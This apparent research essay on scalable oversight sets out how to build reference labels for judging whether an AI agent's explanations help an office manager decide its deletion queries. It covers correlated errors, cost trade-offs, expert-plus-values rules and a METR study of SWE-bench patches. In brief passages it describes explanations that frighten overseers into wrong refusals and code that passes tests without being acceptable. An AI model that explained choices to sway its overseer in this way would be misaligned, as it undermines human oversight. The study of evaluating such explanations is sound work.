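Errors are often not independent. Let *c* be the covariance between the overseer being right and the reference being right, which is the extra share of cases in which both are right, beyond the ar expected by chance. Since a and r stay the same, every extra case in which both are right brings with it an extra case in which both are wrong. Both kinds count as agreement, so

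observed agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r) + 2c

Suppose the weaker explanation, with a = 0.8, draws on an inaccurate summary of the store, and the extended judge relies on the same summary. Both are now wrong in 8% of cases instead of 3%, so c = 0.05 and the weaker explanation's score rises from 71% to 81%. The better explanation uses other sources and still scores 78%, so the weaker one ranks first. In this example, that happens whenever c is above 0.035.

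If label errors favour the worse classifier strongly enough, a larger experiment only makes the wrong result look more certain. Dorner and Hardt show that the chance of identifying the better classifier then falls towards zero as the number of cases grows. Their example is a worse classifier trained on part of the test set.

The overseer and the reference can make the same errors without relying on the same source, if both are biased in the same direction. In a set of 100 proposed deletions, for example, informed managers would refuse 50 and approve 50. A panel of cautious lawyers correctly labels the 50 that should be refused but also marks 20 of the other 50 "refuse", so the reference is right in 80% of cases (r = 0.8). After an accurate explanation, managers decide correctly on 90% of each group. After a frightening one, they refuse every deletion they should refuse but also 40% of those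 they should approve, so they are right 80% of the time overall.

| Matches with the panel's label | Accurate explanation | Frightening explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deletions to refuse, labelled correctly | 45 | 50 |
| 30 deletions to approve, labelled correctly | 27 | 18 |
| 20 deletions to approve, labelled "refuse" | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 74 | 76 |

The frightening explanation comes out 2 points ahead of the accurate one, although it is really 10 points worse. Its c is 0.04, and the accurate explanation's c is 0.

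Evidence from clinical trials shows that one-sided errors do much more harm than random ones. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) reviews simulations that added errors to the recorded outcomes of stroke trials. Misclassifying roughly 2% to 6% of patients is enough to change a trial's result when the errors favour one treatment. It takes far more when errors fall equally on both treatments. In one simulated trial with 5,000 patients, 64.9% of the strokes and similar events had to be misclassified before the result changed.

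The higher r is, the less shared errors can inflate a score. The manager and the reference can't both be wrong more often than the reference is wrong, so 2c can't exceed 2a(1 − r) when the reference is at least as accurate as the manager. With a = 0.8, the inflation can reach 24 points at r = 0.85 but only 1.6 points at r = 0.99.

Hidden-fact tasks therefore have the best protection against shared errors, as long as the planted fact settles the decision. An extended judge is the most exposed to them, because the manager who answers again after a week still has the same misconceptions and ability gap, and has already read the explanation. A panel shares fewer errors with the manager unless it reads the explanation too, but its members may share errors with one another, as the lawyers do here. A panel can also make c negative. If nobody tells it that the clinic took over another practice, it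 will approve the deletion when a well-informed manager refuses, and the explanation that informed the manager will lose a point.

### Estimating accuracy without seeing the truth

All these calculations need a value for r, and nobody can observe the informed decision to measure it. The cheapest approach is to label some cases twice. If both rounds have accuracy r and independent errors, they agree with probability A = r² + (1 − r)², which gives

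r = (1 + √(2A − 1)) ÷ 2

Agreement of 74.5% between rounds implies r = 0.85. For the reading test QuALITY, the majority answer of three new readers matched the label, also a majority answer, on 93.5% of a sample of questions. Each question had four answer options, so if both majorities were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, each was right about 97% of the time.

Few studies collect the data for this. Of the 81 medical panel studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, only 17 gave a figure for agreement. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process on the Results* acknowledges that the organisers of a later stroke trial never sent judged cases back to their experts to see whether they would decide the same way again.

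Repeat labelling also misses any mistake that the labellers make every time. Lawyers who always favour keeping records will agree with themselves perfectly, and the formula will give r = 1. Disagreement is more informative. If two rounds of yes-or-no labels differ on 20% of cases, one label must be wrong in each of those cases, so the rounds' average accuracy is at most 90%. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a formal logic on the fact that two experts who disagree can't both be perfect, while two who agree completely could have any level of accuracy, even zero.

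*Seeded cases* can reveal errors that repetition misses. Researchers mix in cases whose answers they already know, without telling the labellers which ones, and count how many the labellers get right. Pang and colleagues did this on a small scale when they built QuALITY, including one question of their own in every set of ten for the hurried readers, mainly to check that they were making an effort.

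Measuring r takes more seeded cases than that. If a panel labels 45 of 50 correctly, the estimate is 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.96. In the running example, the study would need about 1,000 cases per group if r were 0.79 and about 270 if it were 0.96. The seeded cases must also be as hard as the others, because a panel that finds every planted folder may still overlook a subtler problem in a real store.

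*Latent class analysis* needs no known answers. It is a statistical model that infers the hidden truth from several imperfect labels for the same cases, by finding the accuracies that best explain how often the labels agree. A simplified version needs only the agreement formula. With three sources of labels, let A₁₂ be the agreement between the first and second, and so on. If every source is right more often than wrong, is equally accurate on both answers, and makes errors independently of the others, then

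(2r₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2A₂₃ − 1)

Suppose a group of extended judges agrees with one panel of lawyers on 78% of cases and with a second panel on 74%, while the panels agree with each other on 71%. The right-hand side is 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so the judges' accuracy is 0.90. The same method gives 0.85 for the first panel and 0.80 for the second.

Now suppose the accuracies are the same, but the panels learned from the same few lawsuits and their shared mistakes raise their agreement to 81%. The formula then gives 0.83 for the judges and 0.93 and 0.86 for the panels. The judges are the most accurate source but look like the worst, because they don't share the panels' mistakes.

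*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of five medical tests. Four tended to miss the same infected patients, while the fifth made its errors independently. When the model assumed that all five erred independently, it underestimated the fifth test's specificity, the share of uninfected people it correctly clears. The model's 95% interval for that specificity contained the true value in only 8% of simulations, compared with 97% when the model allowed for the shared errors.

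The assumption also matters with real patients. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 people in Thailand. Their estimate of the proportion of infections that a laboratory culture detects ranged from 60% to 74%, depending on which tests they allowed to share errors.

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says that independence often fails because tests work in similar ways or all detect severe cases more easily. In the clinic example, a folder might be so oddly named that everyone overlooks it. Three sources of yes-or-no labels give too little data to check for this, because they produce only eight possible combinations of labels. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* explains that a model with accuracies for each test and shared errors for every pair then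 has too many unknowns to estimate. Researchers have to assume that some pairs don't share errors.

Even so, using the model is better than treating the reference as perfect. In the simulations, treating the fifth test as perfect produced intervals that never contained the true specificity of any test. Researchers should fit the model under several assumptions about who shares errors with whom, and report the range of results. They should also compare its estimates with some seeded cases, because the model estimates the correct answers only by finding those that best explain the agreement. If judges and panels are all more cautious than the manager, its estimate of the correct answer may be too cautious as well.

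### The price of a usable label

Published prices vary widely, mostly because the amount of reading varies. Pang and colleagues paid careful readers an average of $14.63, including bonuses, to read an article and answer 20 questions about it, or 73 cents an answer. With three or five readers for each question, and allowing for discarded questions, that comes to between $2.50 and $4.10 per usable label, not counting the cost of writing the questions. Researchers could likewise spread the cost of reading over many answers by asking an extended judge to decide 20 queries about one store.

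Long files cost far more to read. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* (Lee, Kross and colleagues, 2023) estimates the work needed to find which of 2,512 hospital patients had talked with a clinician about the goals of their care. Reading every record would have taken about 3,000 hours and cost $195,000, or $78 per patient. Readers could work only about three hours a day before becoming too tired, so a team of three would have needed 67 weeks.

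Expert judgment can be cheap or very expensive. *ExpertQA* (2023) recruited 484 people through an online platform, all with formal education in their field and at least three years' work in it. They were paid $15 an hour and took 13.83 minutes on average to judge an answer. Each answer therefore cost about $3.46 per expert, or just over $10 for a panel of three, before bonuses. Godolphin and colleagues report that expert review of outcomes in nine stroke trials cost between £2,733 and £135,627 per trial. The average cost per corrected outcome was £2,295.

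None of these studies estimated the cost of all three kinds of reference for the same decisions. The next table does so for 200 clinic cases, using only illustrative figures.

| Illustrative costs | Extended judge | Expert panel | Hidden-fact task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, in total | $2,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| Preparing or designing each case | $50 | $50 | $360 (6 hours at $60) |
| Judging or checking each case | $250 (5 hours at $50) | $525 (3.5 hours at $150) | $60 (2 hours at $30) |
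| Total for 200 cases | $62,000 | $121,000 | $85,000 |
| Usable cases | 180 | 170 | 160 |
| Cost per usable label | $344 | $712 | $531 |
| Cost per use over five experiments | $344 | $142 | $106 |

The last row spreads the cost of the reusable labels, those from panels and hidden-fact tasks, over five experiments. Discarded cases matter most for hidden-fact tasks, because researchers have already paid for the design. If only half the cases passed checking, each usable label would cost $850.

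Accuracy changes the comparison again. Suppose, again with invented values, that r is 0.85 for the extended judge, 0.90 for the panel and 0.95 for the hidden-fact task. To compare the two explanations from the running example, researchers would need 604 extended-judge labels for each group of managers, at a total cost of about $416,000. Both groups could share panel or hidden-fact labels, so the total would be about $297,000 for 417 panel labels or $153,000 for 288 hidden-fact labels. The extended judge has the lowest price per label but makes the experiment the most expensive. But if the decisions depend on personal matters, such as the manager's promise to the retiring doctor, r could be much lower for the panel and the hidden-fact task, and their advantage would disappear.

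### When fewer, better labels are worth it

A more accurate label is worth a higher price if it reduces the number of cases needed by enough. In the running example, raising r from 0.85 to 0.95 cuts the cases per group from 604 to 288. If the cases themselves are free, the better label is worth buying at up to 2.1 times the price of the cheaper one. If creating each case and having a manager decide it costs another $50, and the cheaper label costs $20, the better label is worth buying at up to about $97, nearly five times as much.

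Lee and colleagues faced this choice with their hospital records. A full reading would have let them detect a difference as small as 5.4 percentage points between the two groups in their trial. A language model could label the records almost for free, but it found only 82.5% of the patients who had had the conversation and correctly ruled out 89.2% of those who hadn't. When the error rates differ like this, the shrinkage factor is the sum of the two accuracy rates minus 1, or 0.717. That raises the smallest detectable difference to about 7.5 points, close to the 7.6 that Lee and colleagues calculated. They chose a cheaper alternative to a full reading, in which people read only the passages that the model flagged, 0.8% of the total. They expected this to find 92.6% of the patients who had had the conversation, with little loss of power.

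Researchers can also improve accuracy by taking a majority vote on each case. Dorner and Hardt proved that this usually wastes labels when the aim is to find the better of two classifiers. With a large enough budget for labels, it is better to label more cases once each. If each labeller is right 80% of the time, the running example needs 894 cases with one label each. A majority vote of three people is right 89.6% of the time, which reduces the number of cases to 429 but raises the number of labels to 1,288.

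The proof assumes that new cases cost almost nothing, which may be true of photographs from the internet, but deference queries are expensive to create and a manager has to decide each one. With the numbers above, collecting three labels per case is cheaper once a case costs more than about 85% as much as a label. Asking several people is also better when the reference is meant to preserve disagreement. For that purpose, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that the most economical design almost always had more than ten raters per item, often with no more than 1,000 ratings in total.

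Studies of training AI models have measured similar trade-offs, though labels serve a different purpose in training than in scoring. On one set of aerial images, *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) found that clean labels were worth about three times the price of flawed ones on average. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared high-quality labels priced at $1 with lower-quality ones priced at $0.10. Buying only the cheap labels worked best with budgets up to $64, and buying only the high-quality ones worked best above $1,024.

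In clinical trials, expensive labels have often made no difference to the results. Godolphin and colleagues report that expert review of outcomes didn't alter the result of any stroke trial they examined. Reviewing outcomes in ADVANCE, another large trial, probably cost more than a million dollars and had no discernible effect on the main findings, according to *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results*. The doctors who first recorded the outcomes were already fairly accurate, and their errors didn't favour either treatment. In three of the stroke trials, they agreed with the experts about 90% of the time on whether a patient had had a stroke or a similar event. In another trial, agreement was only 54% on a much more subjective question, whether the treatment had caused a patient's complication.

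A researcher testing explanations should therefore first prevent errors that favour one explanation. Blinding whoever sets the reference and giving them the original files cost almost nothing. More hours or more experts mainly reduce random error, which using more cases can also overcome.

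## Combining expert facts, the overseer's values and planted cases

Specialists can work out what would happen if the clinic deleted its backup store, but they don't know how much the office manager would mind each consequence. The manager knows that, but may misread the files. Researchers can therefore ask the specialists only for facts and the manager only for values, and combine their answers using an explicit rule.

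### A rule that joins facts and values

The experts estimate P(o | a), the probability of each outcome *o* if the clinic takes option *a*. The manager states L(o), how bad each outcome would be, and *t*, the highest chance of a disaster they would accept. The rule first discards every option whose chance of disaster is above t. Of those left, it picks the one with the lowest average loss:

average loss of a = sum of P(o | a) × L(o) over every outcome o

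In one version of the clinic case, the law no longer protects the old practice's records, so the manager is free to delete them. Suppose a panel estimates a 4% chance that a former patient will one day need something from the oddly named folder, and a 5% chance that a copy of the folder would fail. Its invented findings are as follows:

| Option | Money | Manager's time | Chance of losing a record that someone needs |
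|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything | $0 | none | 4% |
| Copy the folder, delete the rest | $40 | 4 hours | 0.2% (4% × 5%) |
| Renew the contract | $600 | none | 0% |

Three managers accept all of these facts. A hurried manager values an hour at $100 and puts the loss of a needed record at $8,000. A cautious manager values an hour at $50 and puts the same loss at $50,000. The third uses the cautious manager's figures but has also promised the retiring doctor to keep the archive intact, and would pay $500 to keep that promise.

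| Average loss | Delete everything | Copy the folder | Renew | Informed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried manager | $320 | $456 | $600 | Delete everything |
| Cautious manager | $2,000 | $340 | $600 | Copy the folder |
| Cautious manager with a promise | $2,500 | $840 | $600 | Renew |

A panel that voted for the best option would have given all three managers the same label, which would have been wrong for at least two of them. The risk limit can also change the answer. If the hurried manager would accept at most a 1% chance of losing a needed record, the rule would exclude the first option and select the copy.

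This method also saves work, because researchers can combine the same panel findings with the values of any number of managers.

The calculation also shows how much the estimated chance that someone needs a record can change before a label does. The hurried manager should switch from deleting the folder to copying it if the chance is above 5.8%. The cautious manager should copy it at any chance between 0.5% and 14.4%. If the panel can only say that the chance lies between 2% and 8%, researchers should accept either deleting or copying from the hurried manager, but they can score the cautious manager against a single label, copying.

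### Preferences that form on meeting the case

The rule assumes that people can say how bad an outcome would be before they face it, but *Constructive Alignment* argues that some preferences form only when people face the actual case. A manager asked in general terms to put a number on how bad it would be to lose a record may invent one. They may also not think to mention the promise until they see the doctor's name on a folder.

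Medical research gives this objection some support. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of how well people predict the wishes of someone they may have to make medical decisions for. In one experiment with only 14 pairs, all the decision makers who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with 33% of those who received only a verbal description. A description may leave two people imagining different illnesses. Preferences can also change over time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs in ways that were hard to predict.

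However, many labels need only rough values. The cautious manager should copy the folder whether they value a lost record at $7,000 or $170,000, so it doesn't matter if they can't decide between $30,000 and $60,000. Researchers can also show managers the folder, the contract and the panel's findings without the agent's explanation, then ask about their values again. If the answers change, the later ones are better for the reference, because they are based on more information and the agent's wording can't have influenced them.

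The objection is strongest when the outcomes are unfamiliar and the options are close. The rule then turns an invented number into a definite label, so the manager's own decision after seeing all the facts is a safer reference.

Experts can also introduce values when they choose which outcomes to list. A panel of lawyers might include lawsuits and forget the four hours of copying. The manager should therefore see the list and add to it before the panel estimates probabilities.

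### Learning from better-informed people

Sometimes researchers can't inform the overseer, for example when studying old decisions. Political scientists face this problem with voters, and some estimate "enlightened preferences" from surveys. They record how each person votes, how much the person knows about politics, and background details such as age, income and religion. They then fit a statistical model of how background relates to voting at each level of knowledge, and use it to predict how each person would vote with the same background but the highest level of knowledge.

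In *The Irrational Electorate*, the political scientist Larry Bartels describes applying this method to the American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Voters' actual choices fell about halfway between their predicted informed choices and coin tosses. Many errors cancelled out across the electorate, but the popular vote still differed from the predicted informed result by an average of three percentage points. Incumbents generally did better than they would have with informed voters. Bartels regards Lau and Redlawsk's computed measure of correct voting as less demanding, because it relies on opinions that may rest on mistakes.

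*Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) simulated informed answers to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 election surveys. In the actual answers, the public appeared more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would have if everyone had been equally well informed. In 2001, Martin Gilens tested the effect of information more directly by giving survey respondents specific facts about policies, which changed their attitudes. People with little general political knowledge made less use of these facts, which suggests that they were less able to use information as well as having less of it.

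The main weakness of the statistical method is that well-informed people may differ from otherwise similar people in more than what they know. They may also reason better or hold different values, and the estimated effect of information will include the effects of those differences. Suppose 60% of office managers who know little about medical records would approve a deletion, compared with 20% of knowledgeable managers at similar clinics. Some of the knowledgeable managers may have studied the subject because they were already cautious, so teaching the other managers about medical records might not lower their approval rate to 20%. Even a perfect estimate would describe a group rather than an individual overseer, so it would have the same limits as a comparison between two groups of managers.

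### What relatives know about patients' wishes

Another way to reconstruct a person's decision is to ask someone close to them. When patients can't decide for themselves, doctors often rely on a *surrogate*, usually a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) points out that in many of these cases no option is medically best, so the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits.

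*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates answered questions about hypothetical treatments. Across 2,595 pairs and 19,526 paired answers, surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them beforehand. A reference with this accuracy would hide most of the difference between two explanations. For a yes-or-no decision with independent errors, a real improvement of 10 points would be measured as 3.6 points.

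Later studies found similar figures. In the dementia studies that Clayton and colleagues compared by percentage agreement, median accuracy was 71%, and half the results lay between 64% and 75%. The evidence on whether discussion improves accuracy is mixed. In a study of 300 pairs, detailed conversations about end-of-life care were associated with 1.89 times the odds of a correct prediction. In a study of 2,750 pairs, patients' discussions of their wishes were associated with less uncertainty among surrogates, but not with fewer errors.

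People also overestimate how well they know their partners. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 or over said about their partners' wishes with the partners' own answers. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% answered correctly. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, although those who thought so were more accurate than the rest. On 11 questions about what mattered at the end of life, people gave their partner's exact answer on a four-point scale 5.1 times on average, and correctly said whether something was important to their partner at all 8.6 times.

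*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) suggests that surrogates may make mistakes because their own attitude to risk differs from their partner's, even when they are trying to follow the partner's wishes. A panel of specialists who have never met the clinic's manager is unlikely to be better at guessing how much risk the manager would accept.

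*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes the Patient Preference Predictor, a computer model that Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed in 2014. It would use large surveys to estimate which treatment a patient would want from characteristics such as age, education and religion. It shares a limitation with enlightened preferences, since it describes people similar to the patient rather than the patient personally. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a version built on information about the individual. For most deference queries, it is simpler to ask the overseer directly. The office manager, for example, is available to answer researchers' questions about risk.

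### Specialists who can only rule options out

The rule for combining facts and values needs specialists who can estimate what each option would lead to. On hard problems that cross several fields, there may be no specialist who knows enough to do that, but each may still be able to rule one option out. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but certain that the problem isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows how to measure accuracy from such answers.

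Suppose each question has K possible answers, exactly one of which is right, and a different specialist is responsible for each answer. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's answer is right. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" rules out one answer and leaves K − 1.

Let A be the accuracy of whoever is taking the test, and let q be the share of the "no" cases in which they avoid the ruled-out option. A right answer always avoids it. A wrong answer lands on it once in every K − 1 times, provided that each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. So

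q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2) ÷ (K − 1)

and solving for A gives the estimate

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, someone who avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Picking the specialist at random makes each wrong option equally likely to be the one ruled out. If specialists could choose which option to reject, they might always reject an absurd one that nobody would pick. Then q and the estimated accuracy would both be 100%, however many questions the person got wrong.

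A ruled-out option gives less information than a right answer, so researchers need 1 + (K − 2) ÷ A times as many ruled-out options for the same precision, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is about 3.9 times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tested the method by estimating the accuracy of language models on existing benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the full answer key gave an accuracy of 77.97%. Three estimates, each from 300 ruled-out options, averaged 77.00% but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.49 points. The method is more useful as a supplement to ordinary labels. Adding ruled-out options to 300 ordinary labels reduced the average estimated standard deviation from 2.38 points to 1.79. On a small set of Japanese company reports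 with 16 possible industries, ruled-out options alone gave an estimated accuracy of 10.75%, compared with 19.35% from ordinary labels.

No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the "yes" and "no" answers from the benchmarks' answer keys, so the results support the mathematics but don't show how often a real cardiologist would wrongly rule something out.

The estimate also doesn't fit every deference query, because it assumes one right answer. At the clinic, a lawyer might rule out deleting everything and an engineer might find that nobody could read a copy of the folder, which leaves only renewal. But if the engineer has no objection, both copying and renewing remain, and the choice between them depends on the manager's values. Instead of using the estimate, researchers can then count how often managers choose an option a specialist has ruled out, and use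 the manager's own values to choose among the rest.

### Several references for the same judgments

Researchers who have more than one reference can check whether their conclusion depends on which one they use. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel* for an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on 10 aspects of teaching. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own scores.

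One reference came from a researcher who reviewed the experts' scores and discussion and had also seen the AI's comments. The other four came from simple calculations on the scores the experts gave before seeing the AI.

| Reference | Experts' average error before seeing the AI | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's decision | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Mean, rounded | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
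| Mean without the highest and lowest scores | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Median | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Most common score | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

The experts improved against every reference, but nearly three times as much against the first as against the last. The AI's own result depended even more on the choice of reference. Its average error was 0.85 points against the mean without the extreme scores, about the same as the median expert's, but only 0.55 points against the researcher's decisions.

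Incorporation bias probably explains part of this, since the researcher had read the AI's comments. But the AI was sometimes right when the experts were wrong. In a video about cell division, it flagged that the narrator had put DNA copying in the wrong phase, which all 12 experts had missed. References built from the experts' first scores would count that correction as an error. They also favour those first scores, because each expert's score helped to set the standard. So the true improvement could be larger than these references suggest, although some of it may come from scoring the same videos a second time.

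Dong and colleagues also changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points before showing them to the experts. They kept 26 of these 34 planted errors and dropped the rest, mostly for reasons that would also spoil a mock clinic case, such as needing knowledge from outside the video. The experts rated how far they agreed with each score. When a random planted error was compared with a random correct AI score, the planted error had the lower rating 77% or 78% of the time, depending on which of the five references was used. The figure varied so little because the researchers knew which errors they had planted and needed a reference only to decide which of the other scores were correct.

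Noticing an error did not always lead to a better decision. The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, but changed their own scores in only 21% of cases where they saw one, compared with 17% when the AI was correct. An experiment on deference queries should therefore record what managers decide as well as what they think of the explanation.

### Code that passes its tests

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares automated tests with the judgement of people who have to maintain the code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects. AI models write changes to the code, and automated tests check whether the changes fix the problem. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or an AI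 had written each one.

METR also planted 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Most of the rest were close, since the maintainers judged the human changes to be, on average, about 90% of the way to acceptable. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, compared with 35 points before it.

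The adjustment uses the rejected human changes to measure noise in the maintainers' decisions. But standards may have risen since the projects accepted those changes, and the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. The models also had only one attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025, so current models may do better.

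For a reference judgment, the maintainers' reasons matter more than the size of the gap. They rejected some changes because the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else, facts the tests had missed. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which reflects what maintainers want from their code. Better tests could catch the factual failures, but researchers need to ask the maintainers about their standards, just as they have to ask the office manager about the promise.

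### Building the reference step by step

Suppose researchers want to compare two styles of explanation, using a group of office managers and 200 queries from the clinic's agent. They could build the reference as follows:

1. Write down whose decision the reference represents, when that person has to decide, which options they have and what anyone could have found out by then. Otherwise the specialists may supply the legally correct answer or their own preference, and hindsight may influence the labels.

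2. Before the managers read any explanation, ask what they value. This includes the cost of their time, how bad each outcome would be, how much risk they accept and any promises they have made. Doing this first stops the explanations from shaping the values that researchers later use to score them.

3. Give specialists the original files, without the agent's explanation or any news of what happened later. They should estimate the probabilities separately, discuss their differences, give a range for each estimate and rule out any option that the facts exclude. Withholding the explanation prevents incorporation bias, and asking for facts instead of a recommendation keeps the specialists' own priorities out of the label.

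4. Apply the decision rule to each manager's values, using the whole range of each estimate. If the label changes within the range, accept every answer it allows. This avoids marking a manager wrong on a decision that was too close to call.

5. Test the rule on about 30 extra cases. Give the managers the specialists' findings, with no explanation from the agent and no deadline, and compare their decisions with the computed labels. A mismatch may reveal a value nobody asked about, or a fact that a manager couldn't use until someone stated its consequences. After making corrections, test the rule again on new cases, since it will naturally fit the ones that prompted the changes.

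6. Add about 40 planted cases, in pairs that differ by one decisive fact, and show each manager only one case from a pair. The pairs expose explanations that simply frighten managers into refusing. Ask people who haven't seen the labels to check the full contents first, to catch wrong labels. Some of the planted cases can also serve as seeded cases for the specialists, to reveal mistakes that they all share.

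7. Assign the explanations at random, and include some cases with no explanation and some in which the agent recommends the wrong option. Without these, managers could score well by already knowing the answer or by trusting the agent every time.

8. Score the planted cases separately from the others, and look into every case where a manager's own informed decision differs from the computed label. If one style of explanation wins on the planted cases and the other wins on the computed labels, report both results. Choosing a reference after seeing the scores would let the researchers pick the winner.
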